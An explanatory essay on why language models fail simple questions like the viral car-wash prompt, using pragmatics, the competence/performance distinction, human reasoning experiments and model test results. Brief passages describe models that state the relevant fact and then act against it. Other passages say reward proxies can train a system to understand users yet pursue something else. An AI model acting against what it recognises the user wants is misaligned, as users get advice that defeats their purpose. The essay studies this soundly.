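# Do AI Failures on Simple Instructions Show an Unusual Intelligence or a Brittle System?

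## The dispute and the terms it uses

A user tells a chat assistant that he wants to wash his car and that the car wash is 50 metres away, then asks whether to walk or drive. Many assistants recommend walking, which would leave the car at home.

The question first appeared on Mastodon, a social network, and spread widely in February 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that the person who posted it had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and that all four told him to walk. These products run on large language models, which are programs that learn from text to predict the next piece of text and that developers then train further to follow instructions. Since models of this kind also solve research-level problems in mathematics, the failure started an argument about what their ability amounts to. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t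 mean what you think* describes two camps on social media: sceptics who took the answer as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all, and defenders who blamed the testers for an unclear question. These positions leave out other possibilities, as at least four explanations fit the wrong answer, and they call for different responses from anyone who relies on such a system.

One explanation is that the system misread the request. It competently worked out how a person best covers 50 metres, but the user had a different task in mind. On this view, a very able system can give a strange answer because it interprets words in a way nobody expected, and the remedy is clearer wording. For example, the user could add that the car is parked in his driveway.

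A less flattering explanation is that the ability itself is brittle, meaning that it fails when the input changes in a way that should not matter to the task. If so, better wording helps only by luck, since the next harmless change may bring the failure back. Users can protect themselves by testing the system on many variants of a task before trusting it with that task, and by adding redundancy, such as a second system or a person who checks the result.

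The system may also have known what the user meant and done something else. "Known" here means only that the relevant fact appears in the system's own output, or that the system supplies it when asked directly. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reproduces an answer in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose walking. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,145 tasks with impossible premises, partly to separate models that miss the problem from models that point it out and carry on regardless, and they found plenty of both. Spelling out the fact is unlikely to help the second kind of model much, because it already had it. The obvious remedy is to train the system to act on what it has recognised, but Wu and colleagues closed much of the gap with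 light changes to the prompt and no retraining.

Finally, the request or the test may be at fault, in which case the test should be improved and the system may need no change. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said of viral puzzles in general that it is unsurprising when a machine misses the intent of a deliberately unclear question. A wrong answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence of stupidity. She also said that the car-wash question no longer works because it has circulated so widely that models have learned it. If so, a right answer to the original wording is now weak evidence of reasoning.

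More than one of these explanations can be true of the same failure, but a wrong diagnosis can still lead to a fix that doesn't last. A company that treats brittleness as misreading will reword its requests until the failures it has seen disappear, and will see new ones when its customers phrase things their own way.

### From an instruction to an answer

A language model receives a request as part of one long text. The text usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that offers the product and which the user normally does not see. The user prompt, which is the request itself, comes later, along with any earlier turns of the conversation. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, accordingly treats users and the operators who build products on the model as separate parties.

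The system prompt can determine whether a model answers correctly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of the car-wash question on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials when the system prompt consisted only of an instruction about how to structure its reasoning. When the experimenters placed the same instruction inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The test covers only one model and one question, but it shows that a user who judges "the model" is also judging a system prompt they have probably never read.

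Software then cuts the whole text into tokens. A token is a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and each one has a number in a fixed list. The model works on these numbers rather than on letters, which is one reason language models have had trouble counting the letters in a word.

From the sequence of tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the list:

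P(next token | all the tokens before it)

It learns to do this in the first and largest phase of training. Developers run the model over a huge corpus of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. They do this by minimising the average of −log P over the corpus, where P is that probability. The value of −log P is small when P is high and large when P is low. This procedure doesn't check whether advice would work. In most text where somebody has a short way to go, walking is sensible, and the weights come to reflect that. Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, explains the car-wash answer in roughly this way, saying that a model can go wrong on a question if it hasn't seen one like it before. Researchers with access to a model's weights can measure the tendency. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)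 does so by comparing the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" at the point where the answer begins.

After this phase, a model does little except continue text. If given a question, it may produce four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions followed by good responses, so that the most probable continuation of a request becomes an attempt to fulfil it.

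Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the developers adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score may come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The score is always a proxy for what the developers want, and an answer can score well without being what they want. This is one way a system could come to represent a user's meaning quite well and still act on something else. Anthropic writes that by helpfulness it does not mean "naive instruction-following", and concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

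The system writes an answer by drawing one token at random according to the computed probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the computation for the next token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the model gives "drive" a probability of 0.6 and "walk" 0.4, a temperature of 0.7, the value Li and colleagues used, changes these to about 0.64 and 0.36. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of "drive" approaches one. At ordinary settings, the same prompt can therefore produce opposite answers. Wunderlich put the car-wash question to GPT-5 ten times, and it answered correctly seven times. A model with a true success rate of 70% will usually pass a single trial, but has only about a 3% chance of passing ten in a row. Most of these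 failures become famous through a screenshot of one exchange, which is poor evidence for any of the four explanations.

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the text from which they predict the next one, so a fact that comes up in the reasoning can change the conclusion. Hay said that the models that fail the car-wash question are typically small or have this "thinking" switched off. Kimi K2 Thinking was one exception, answering correctly in two out of ten runs in Wunderlich's test. A correction typed by the user also joins the text and can change later answers in that conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user may well meet the same mistake.

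### What a speaker leaves unsaid

Calling an answer a misreading presupposes that the instruction meant something beyond its words. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of this further meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion, which he thought depended entirely on the speaker's intentions. "Could you close the door?" has the form of a question about ability, but almost everyone understands it as a request.

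Grice's explanation is that conversation is usually cooperative, so hearers expect a remark to suit the purpose of the exchange at that point. He spelled out this expectation in four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), say what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear and orderly (Manner). Hearers use these expectations to work out what a speaker has implied, which Grice called a conversational implicature. In his example, one person says that he is low on petrol, and another replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply does not entail that the station is open, but it would be irrelevant if the station were closed. The hearer has no reason to think that the speaker has stopped cooperating, so he concludes that the speaker believes it is open. The speaker can cancel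 the implication without contradicting himself by adding that he does not know whether the station is open.

The same reasoning gives the intended reading of the car-wash question. The user's remark that he wants to wash his car is relevant only if washing it is the purpose of the trip, so the car has to go too. But the maxims can also be used to argue that the question is at fault. A cooperative speaker does not ask what he can easily work out for himself, or mention a distance that doesn't affect the answer. A hearer who expects this might suppose that the car is already at the car wash, or that the user wants advice about short trips. Some people also seem to get the question wrong. Wunderlich reports that 71.5% of the 10,000 people who saw it with two buttons and no further context chose driving.

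Some critics find Grice's maxims too loosely worked out to explain the phenomena, and Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber proposed to derive them from more general principles, in what became relevance theory. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025), which works in that tradition, gives an example in which Peter offers Mary coffee and she answers that she does not want energizing drinks at this time of day. To understand her, Peter has to supply the premise that coffee is an energizing drink and the conclusion that she does not want any. The car-wash question likewise needs a premise from outside the sentence, that a car must be at the car wash for anyone to wash it there. A hidden constraint is an unstated fact of this kind that decides which action is right. Unlike Mary, who means Peter to supply her premise, the man with the dirty car may never have thought about his.

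Terry Winograd, a computer scientist known for early programs that handled English, observed in *Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973) that conversation depends on "an intelligent hearer" who fills in whatever is missing. *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (Winograd and Flores, 1986) illustrates this with an exchange about a refrigerator. One person asks whether there is any water in it, and another says yes. When the first person looks, sees none and asks where it is, the other answers that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

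The reply is true, but it fails because the person who asked was presumably thirsty. Had he wanted to store something that moisture would spoil, he would have needed to know about the eggplant. Wikiquote's *Terry Winograd* reprints a passage that concludes that a fitting answer has to be relevant to the background of purposes behind the question. The passage also says that "our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit". If this is right, clearer wording can only partly prevent misreading, since any instruction, however long, leaves out some of its background.

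John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, admitted in his reply (1986) that examples such as the refrigerator were a problem for the formal methods then in use, but he was not persuaded that this was fatal to the project. He thought that a proper treatment would need considerable development of non-monotonic reasoning, a kind of logic in which a new fact can overturn a conclusion already drawn, and perhaps a formal theory of contexts. Cancelling an implicature involves this kind of reasoning, since the hearer concludes that the station is open and gives up that conclusion when the speaker goes on. The dispute at that time was over whether anyone could write down the necessary knowledge as rules. Language models acquire their knowledge from text instead, and the car-wash failures have reopened the question of how dependably they apply it.

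In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) retell the refrigerator exchange and say that a competent person either knows enough of the context to guess right or knows to ask. An assistant could ask too, but Hay and Danilevsky both doubt that users would tolerate one that asked constantly.

### Misreading, execution error and brittleness

A misreading is a failure in which the system carries out a task other than the one intended. In an example from Schneier and Raghavan, an agent asked to get coffee buys a coffee plantation. This is also a literal-minded failure, because the result fits the wording of the request but defeats its evident purpose. Not every misreading is literal-minded. The intended reading of the request to close the door differs from its literal form, and a system could choose another non-literal reading that is just as wrong.

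An execution error is a failure in which the system attempts the intended task but does it wrongly. For example, a system asked to sum a column of figures sets out to add them but drops a digit. Whether it lacks the ability or merely slipped on this occasion is a separate question.

A misreading and a plain failure can produce the same wrong answer. Schneier and Raghavan mention a request for third-quarter figures that returns second-quarter figures, and they class it as plain failure. They are probably right. But suppose the company's financial year begins in April and the system took "third quarter" to mean July to September. It would then have correctly retrieved the figures for those months, which the company files under its second quarter, and the failure would be a misreading. Only further evidence, such as the system's working or its answers to related requests, could show which had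 happened.

A system is brittle if it tends to fail when its input changes in a way that should not matter to the task. For example, it might total an invoice correctly but get the total wrong when only the supplier's name is different. Brittleness describes a pattern across many inputs, whereas "misreading" and "execution error" classify a single failure, so the categories overlap. If a system reads a request correctly in one phrasing but misreads it in another with the same meaning, the failure is a misreading and the system is also brittle. Showing that a particular failure was a misreading therefore does not show that the system isn't brittle. Someone defending the system would also have to show that it applies the same unexpected reading across phrasings that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task.

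## Ability, performance and how a task is understood

Someone who drops a digit while adding a column of figures may still know how to add. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction for language between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of the language, and performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who knows how to conjugate "swim" but says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake. Native speakers also get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, not because they don't know the grammar. By contrast, an English speaker who has never learned Mandarin can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they lack the knowledge.

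Firestone, a psychologist, wants researchers to make the same distinction when they judge machines. He writes mainly about image classifiers, programs that label pictures. These programs rival people on many photographs, but one took an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Several research groups concluded from such errors that machines process images in a fundamentally different way from people. Firestone replies that the errors may be superficial, since a system can have a capacity and be unable to show it in a particular test. Infants, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet in experiments they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone takes this to mean that infants expect unsupported things to fall, and that they may drop toys only because their motor control is poor.

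A fair comparison therefore has to allow for the constraints on each side, and Firestone describes three ways to do this. One is to give the machine human limits. Researchers can make a classifier label a photograph of a cat as a dog through changes too small for a person to see. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that still fooled them. The changes that worked gave the cat visibly doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also took it for a dog.

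Testers can also give people the same limits as the machine. Some image classifiers can only choose from a fixed list of labels, and they label some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns with a few labels from that list, and people picked the machine's label more often than chance. Beating chance is a low bar, but the result suggests that some of the strangeness of the machine's answers came from the list.

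Finally, people and machines may need different test materials. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but fail abruptly when the piece is slightly smaller. Ullman and colleagues tested classifiers on pieces chosen through experiments on people. The classifiers seemed to decline gradually, and the researchers took this as a basic difference between human and machine recognition. But when Funke and colleagues used pieces chosen through experiments on a classifier, its accuracy fell just as sharply as people's.

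The method can also show that a machine lacks an ability. Kim and colleagues trained nine image classifiers to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best classifier was still not significantly above chance after a million. Sharper human eyesight did not explain the gap, people and classifiers chose between the same two answers, and the shapes did not obviously favour people. Firestone concludes that these classifiers lacked the ability to judge whether shapes were the same.

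### Four explanations of a wrong answer

Psychologists argued about human errors in this way long before the debate about chatbots. From the 1970s onwards, experiments showed that people regularly give wrong answers to problems in logic and probability, and researchers disagreed about whether this meant that people are irrational. In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West sorted the defences of human reason into four explanations for these errors.

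- **Performance error.** The person knows how to solve the problem but has a momentary lapse of attention or memory. If the experimenter gives the same problem again, the error should not reliably come back.
- **Computational limitation.** The problem demands more memory or processing than the person has, so the error will tend to recur.
- **Wrong norm.** The person understood the problem as intended, but the experimenter marked the answer against the wrong standard.
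- **Different construal.** The person took the problem to be a different one and answered that one correctly. This error should recur too, because someone who has misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it again.

People arguing about AI call a different construal of the task a misreading. A wrong norm is one way a test can be at fault, as when a benchmark has a faulty answer key. A performance error or a computational limitation leads to an execution error. The psychologists assumed that their subjects were trying to answer, so their list has no category for a system that understood the request and did something else. It also has no category for brittleness, which could come from a limitation or from an unstable construal.

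Stanovich and West tested the explanations by checking whether the same people made errors on different tasks. If all errors were momentary lapses, someone who got one problem wrong would be no more likely than anyone else to get a different one wrong. But scores on several quite different reasoning tasks had correlations of 0.25 to 0.40, so lapses could explain only a small part of the errors. Computational limits seemed to matter more. Students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, also did better on the reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.47 for syllogisms whose logic conflicted with common belief.

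Stanovich and West found the opposite pattern on one problem. They asked students to imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a test that always detects it but also wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. They then asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen person with a positive result had the disease. The standard calculation gives just under 2%, because about 50 healthy people test positive for every sick one. Yet the students who answered over 90% had higher SAT scores than those who answered under 10%. Stanovich and West took this as a sign that the textbook norm might not be the only reasonable one for the problem. Their inference rests on the assumption that people who understand a problem better tend to move towards the right answer, which is plausible but hard to prove.

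### The Linda problem

The best-known dispute over how people understand a task concerns a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked people to rank several statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Between 80% and 90% ranked the longer statement as more probable.

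In probability theory this cannot be right. If T stands for being a bank teller and F for being active in the feminist movement, then

P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F given T)

and since P(F given T) is at most one, P(T and F) cannot exceed P(T). Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy, and attributed it to people judging by how well each statement resembles the description of Linda.

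Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that most of these people were answering a different question. "Probable" has several ordinary meanings, including "plausible" and "credible", and hearers choose among them by expecting the speaker to be relevant, as Grice described. Linda's student days don't affect the mathematical answer, since the rule gives the same answer for any woman. Readers who assume the description is there for a reason will therefore look for a meaning of "probable" that makes use of it. A feminist bank teller makes a more plausible story than a bank teller alone, so their ranking is sensible on that reading.

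To test this, they gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the usual ranking. The students then had to explain the task to an imaginary participant who did not know the German word for probability. They produced 39 paraphrases of the word, only seven of which were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who had broken the rule gave no mathematical ones. This supports the reinterpretation, but the students paraphrased the word after ranking the statements, so some may have chosen a meaning to suit their answer.

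Their next experiment is harder to explain away in that way. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reasoned that students who had first rated how typical a bank teller Linda was would already have used the description, and would expect the probability question to be about something new. Among students in Salzburg who received only the probability question, 88% (21 of 24) broke the rule, compared with 59% (13 of 22) of those who rated typicality first. When students thought aloud, rating typicality first reduced the figure from 82% to 27%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made the effect so much larger. The rating question may also have helped students notice that resemblance and probability differ, in which case it improved their reasoning as well as their reading of the question.

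Replacing the word "probability" produced the largest change. Hertwig and Gigerenzer told students about 200 women chosen for an opinion poll, with much the same background as Linda, and asked them to estimate how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the rule in one experiment, and only three of 23 did in another. Kahneman and Tversky had explained such improvements by saying that an explicit group makes it easy to see that one class contains the other. So Hertwig and Gigerenzer tried a version that mentioned the group of 200 but kept the word "probability", and 67% (16 of 24) still broke the rule. Only 16% did when the question asked "how many" without giving a number for the group. Part of the difference between the original task and the "how many" version comes from asking for an estimate instead of a ranking, an effect Hertwig and Gigerenzer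 put at roughly 30 percentage points.

If the word "probable" causes the conjunction fallacy, the error should disappear when the question avoids that word. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people which statement they would bet on to win 10 dollars, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller, down from 89%. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues combined bets with statements that could only be read as conjunctions, and found the fallacy as often as under the usual instructions. People might also have read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", which would make their choice correct. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson worded their bets to discourage this reading, and people still made the error frequently.

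The two camps also tried to settle part of the matter together, using an arbiter and tests agreed in advance (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). Here the disputed word was "and". Hertwig thought that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone who was either, and he proposed "and are" as a clearer wording. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 participants. FORRT's register of replications, in its entry on the 2001 paper, lists the outcome as mixed. The error appeared for Linda even though the question asked for frequencies, and the clearer wording made no detectable difference, but the error did not appear for a second character, James.

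Stanovich and West found that of 150 students who took the Linda problem, 121 broke the conjunction rule, and their average SAT score was 82 points lower than that of the 29 who did not. If the popular ranking came from a more intelligent reading of the question, the 121 should have had the higher scores. But admissions tests also reward guessing what a tester wants, so the 29 may have followed the rule partly because they were better at recognising a probability exercise. On balance, misreading explains a real part of the Linda result, but a good deal of error remains after experimenters remove the ambiguity.

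### Piaget's rows of counters

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget showed children two rows with equal numbers of counters and asked whether they had the same number. Once a child said yes, Piaget spread out one row and asked again. Children younger than about six or seven often said that the longer row now had more. Piaget concluded that they did not yet understand conservation, the principle that a quantity stays the same when only its arrangement changes.

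James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson (1974) thought that the adult's behaviour might be misleading the children. When an adult deliberately rearranges something and then repeats a question, it is natural to assume the question is about the change, so a child could take a question about number to be about length. They tested 80 children aged between about four and six, and in one condition a "naughty teddy" came out of its box and disturbed the row, apparently by accident. Most of the children then said the numbers were still equal, but only a minority did when the adult had moved the counters. In the same year, Susan Rose and Marion Blank reported that six-year-olds also did better when the experimenter asked the question only once, after the change.

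Chris Moore and Douglas Frye (1986) suggested that the misbehaving teddy succeeded by distracting children. A child who has stopped watching the counters may repeat the earlier answer, which happens to be right. Moore and Frye also included trials in which the number did change, and on these the teddy made answers worse, as one would expect if the children were not attending to the counters. A simpler objection to McGarrigle and Donaldson is that older children pass Piaget's version despite its awkward question, so something develops between the ages of four and seven, even if part of it is a better sense of what adults mean by their questions.

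Moore and Frye's control is useful for many other tasks. A change of procedure that raises the score may reveal an existing ability, or it may lead the subject to the right answer in some other way. Experimenters can tell these apart by including cases in which the right answer is different. For the car-wash question, an equivalent would be a version in which the car is already at the car wash. A model that still answers "drive" has learned which answer to give without taking account of where the car is.

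### Two ways to underrate a language model

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, to avoid the question of whether a model knows anything. They observe that researchers readily use the distinction to discount a model's successes, for example by suggesting that it memorised the answers, but hardly ever to discount its failures. They think this reflects a bias towards human standards, and they describe two forms of that bias.

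They call one of them auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack it, when something incidental may have caused the failure. Their clearest example comes from Hu and Frank (2024), who studied whether models are sensitive to grammar. One method was to show a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which was better English. The other was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking it anything. Models often did better by the second method. To answer the explicit question, a model must track grammar, but it must also make a judgement about the sentences and report it by number. A tester who used only the explicit question could conclude that a model was insensitive to grammar when it merely handled such questions badly.

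The conditions of a test can also favour one side. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When Lampinen (2023) gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

Limited computation can also hide an ability. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the user allows. In one test, it had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone putting glow sticks into mason jars had to buy larger jars. With the same question and weights, the model favoured "jars", which makes no sense, after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more.

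The other bias is mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to dismiss a model's solution because people would solve the problem differently, even when the model performs at least as well. Millière and Rathkopf ask us to imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition unlike the one people use. They say it would be competent at addition, whereas a model that looked up answers in a table of memorised sums would not, because it could not solve new ones. Nanda and colleagues (2022) found a similar real case in a small model they trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic a clock uses when three hours after eleven is two. The model had learned a general method that treated the numbers as rotations around a circle and combined them using trigonometry. Hardly anybody adds like that, but the method works on pairs of numbers that were not in the training data. For part of training,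 memorised answers interfered with this method, so the model performed worse on new problems than the method would have allowed.

These examples come from tests in which researchers could compare conditions closely or inspect the model's workings. They show that testers have sometimes missed a model's hidden competence, but not that the model had such competence in any particular failure that has gone viral.

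### When competence becomes an excuse

One objection to the idea of "competence hidden by performance" is that it can excuse any error. A defender can always say that the system was distracted, short of resources or answering another question. Kahneman made this complaint in 1981 about defenders of human rationality. He compared their four explanations to a defence lawyer's pleas: "temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment, or judicial mistakes".

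The objection works against a defender who names the excuse only after seeing the failure, but it has much less force against one who says in advance which constraint is responsible and what will happen without it. If limited memory is the cause, performance should recover when the tester supplies more memory and no other help. Other tasks that need the same memory should also go wrong, even if they call for different abilities. And the extra memory should do little for a system that really cannot do the task, since otherwise the tester may have supplied part of the solution. Firestone's same-or-different case shows that such a claim can fail, because the classifiers still could not do the task after the likely constraints had been ruled out. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct check is to look inside the model, and researchers have also built behavioural tests that distinguish a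 different reading of the task from a failure of ability.

Deciding which conditions count as ideal is harder, because almost any system could meet almost any standard with enough help. Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking at how the system works when it succeeds. If a failure is caused by parts that contribute nothing to its successes, the failure is incidental to the competence. The criterion is reasonable but hard to apply to a large model whose workings nobody fully understands. People could also still disagree about cases such as the glow sticks. Someone who thinks that reasoning ability includes reasoning quickly will say that the model was less able when it had fewer steps.

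In 1987, Howard Margolis raised a further objection to claims of misreading. He agreed that people who get these problems wrong are usually giving sensible answers to some other question, but he pointed out that this question is often so far from anything the experimenter's words could plausibly mean that choosing it is itself a serious error. The same objection applies to AI models. If a model consistently answers a different question, its failure is systematic, but someone defending it as a misreading would still have to argue that the interpretation was reasonable.

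### The letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, people often tried to embarrass chat assistants by asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Many assistants answered two, but the correct answer is three.

Judging the answer by the wrong norm can hardly explain the failure, since nobody disputes how the word is spelled. A momentary lapse is also unlikely to be the main cause. Random sampling of tokens may affect any one answer, but it would not explain why so many users got the answer "two" from so many models.

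A computational limitation is a much better candidate. The software that prepared text for GPT-4 split the word "strawberry", when it stood alone, into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". The model received these tokens as numbers that don't show the letters, so it had to rely on what it had learned about spelling from its training text. A person would be in a similar position if they had only heard a word spoken and had to count its letters in an unfamiliar script. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) tested this by changing how strings of letters were divided into tokens, and found that models' accuracy at counting letters changed substantially.

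Tokens may not be the whole explanation, because models also have trouble with counting itself. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles that involve continuing a pattern, such as ABC becoming ABE. Webb and colleagues had found that models matched or surpassed average human performance on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzle used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do unreliably unless they can run a program. Nan Xu and Xuezhe Ma (2024), who studied the strawberry question among others, doubted that tokens or any other built-in defect made such errors inevitable. They found that having the model reason before answering was the most reliable remedy. This is consistent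 with a limit on how much a model can work out in one go, and suggests that the models had at least some of the competence they needed.

The remaining explanation is that the models interpreted the question differently. People who are unsure how to spell "strawberry" usually wonder whether the second half has one r or two. It has two, and a model trained on human writing might well have interpreted the user's question as this more common one. The explanation is appealing because it would make the wrong answer correct for that question. It is also easy to test. If it is right, the error should disappear when the user asks for every r in the whole word, and it should not occur with made-up strings of letters, which nobody has doubts about spelling.

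Published evidence favours limits on access to letters and on counting as the explanation. Models miscount letters in strings where spelling cannot be in doubt, and a different reading of the question cannot explain those errors. That reading could still have contributed to the answer "two" for this word, but no experiment appears to have shown that it did. Testing this now would require less famous words with the same pattern, because a current model may have learned the answer to the original question.

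## Telling a different reading from a failed ability

Made-up strings of letters make a good test because they rule out one explanation of a miscount and leave the others standing. A short formula shows the logic of such tests. It is only an illustration, since a language model need not pick a reading first and then act on it:

P(success) = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Here r is the chance that the system takes the intended reading, a is its success rate when it does, and b is the rate at which some other reading gives the right answer by luck.

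Suppose two assistants each succeed 30% of the time. The first takes the intended reading 30% of the time, always succeeds when it does, and never succeeds otherwise (r = 0.3, a = 1, b = 0). The second always takes the intended reading but can do the task only 30% of the time (r = 1, a = 0.3). If the user adds a sentence that rules out every other reading, r becomes 1 for both, so the first assistant's success rate rises to 100% and the second's stays at 30%. An assistant with both problems ends up in between. With r = 0.6, a = 0.5 and b = 0, it also starts at 30%, and the same sentence raises it to 50%.

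The formula only separates a different reading from everything else, so it cannot distinguish between the other three explanations on Stanovich and West's list. A system that understands the request but does something else would also produce a low value of a.

### How a clarification can mislead

The calculation assumes that the added sentence changes r but not a, and many clarifications change both. A user who writes "remember that the car has to be at the car wash" clarifies the question but also does the only reasoning it required. A system that could never have worked this out itself will now answer correctly, and its improvement will look the same as that of a system that had only misread the question.

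An extra sentence can also help for reasons unrelated to its content. It makes the prompt longer, breaks up a familiar wording and mentions the car again. Experimenters can allow for this with a control clause of the same length, in the same position and about the same object, but irrelevant to the decision, such as a remark about the car's colour. Subtracting the control clause's effect from the clarification's effect leaves the effect of the content.

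That part may still come from a cue that gives away the answer. Moore and Frye's remedy for the counters, adding a case with a different right answer, works here too. A system that uses the information will switch to "drive" when told that the car is in the driveway and stay with "walk" when told that it is already at the car wash.

### The car-wash results

The post that made the car-wash question famous dates from 15 February 2026. Four days later, Wunderlich published a much larger test on the website of Opper, a company whose service connects customers to many models. He asked 53 models the question with no system prompt, and made each choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single attempt, 11 chose driving, the right answer, and 42 chose walking. He then ran each model ten times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 gave both answers.

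A model's size or age did not predict whether it passed. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer and larger, was right in four. Some right answers were also weak evidence of ability. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the single attempt because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it repeated this argument but recommended walking every time, so its one success belongs under b in the formula.

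Wunderlich's figure for people, 71.5% correct, comes from a survey of 10,000 respondents by Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments. This was a vendor's survey, not a controlled study, and some of the people who pressed "walk" may hardly have read the question. Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but seven models scored above 71.5% in his own results, which leaves 46. Like the test of the models, the survey doesn't show why wrong answers were given. The other 28.5% may have misunderstood the question, assumed that the car was already there, or been careless.

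*The Carwash Test, Part II*, by Christopher Horrocks, reports 51 later runs in consumer chat products, from 3 May 2026, with slightly different wording ("My car is dirty. The carwash is 100 feet away."). Twenty-one gave the wrong answer. In OpenAI's own product, every GPT model failed with extended reasoning off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. This fits what Chris Hay told IBM about models with "thinking" disabled, but it does not settle which explanation is right. Longer reasoning might lead a model to revise its first interpretation or to make an inference it had not yet made, and either would change the answer from "walk" to "drive".

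One of Horrocks's transcripts does look like a misreading. In April, DeepSeek R1's written reasoning reached the right answer, then treated the question as a riddle and ended with "walk". In May, the model still treated it as some kind of riddle but kept the right answer. Horrocks attributes the change to an update by DeepSeek. But his method, described in *The Carwash Test*, uses a single response in a fresh chat for each run, and Wunderlich's ten-run results show how easily the answer can change from one run to the next.

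### Telling the model where the car is

If models go wrong because they assume the car is already at the car wash, telling them where it is should correct them. One user tried this soon after the question spread. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode on, recommended walking. When the user added that the car was at home, it recommended driving. It also suggested walking over first to check for a queue, then coming back for the car. We would expect this result from a misreading, but the test included only one answer to each version.

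*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tried something similar with 20 runs per condition on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never answered the bare question correctly. When the system prompt described the user, including the make of her car and that it was in the driveway, the model was right in 6 of 20 runs. If its only problem had been a mistaken belief about the car's location, this information should have raised r to 1 and the score to nearly 100%. The model still failed 14 times, so either it had not been wrong about the location, or it did not use the information.

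The model did much better, answering correctly in 17 of 20 runs, when a different prompt asked it to write down the situation, task, action and result before advising. This prompt contained no facts about the car. The model's description of the task was mainly about the car in all 17 correct runs, as in "get your car to the car wash", and about getting the person there in the three failures. In the formula's terms, the model took the intended reading 85% of the time, always succeeded when it did, and never did otherwise.

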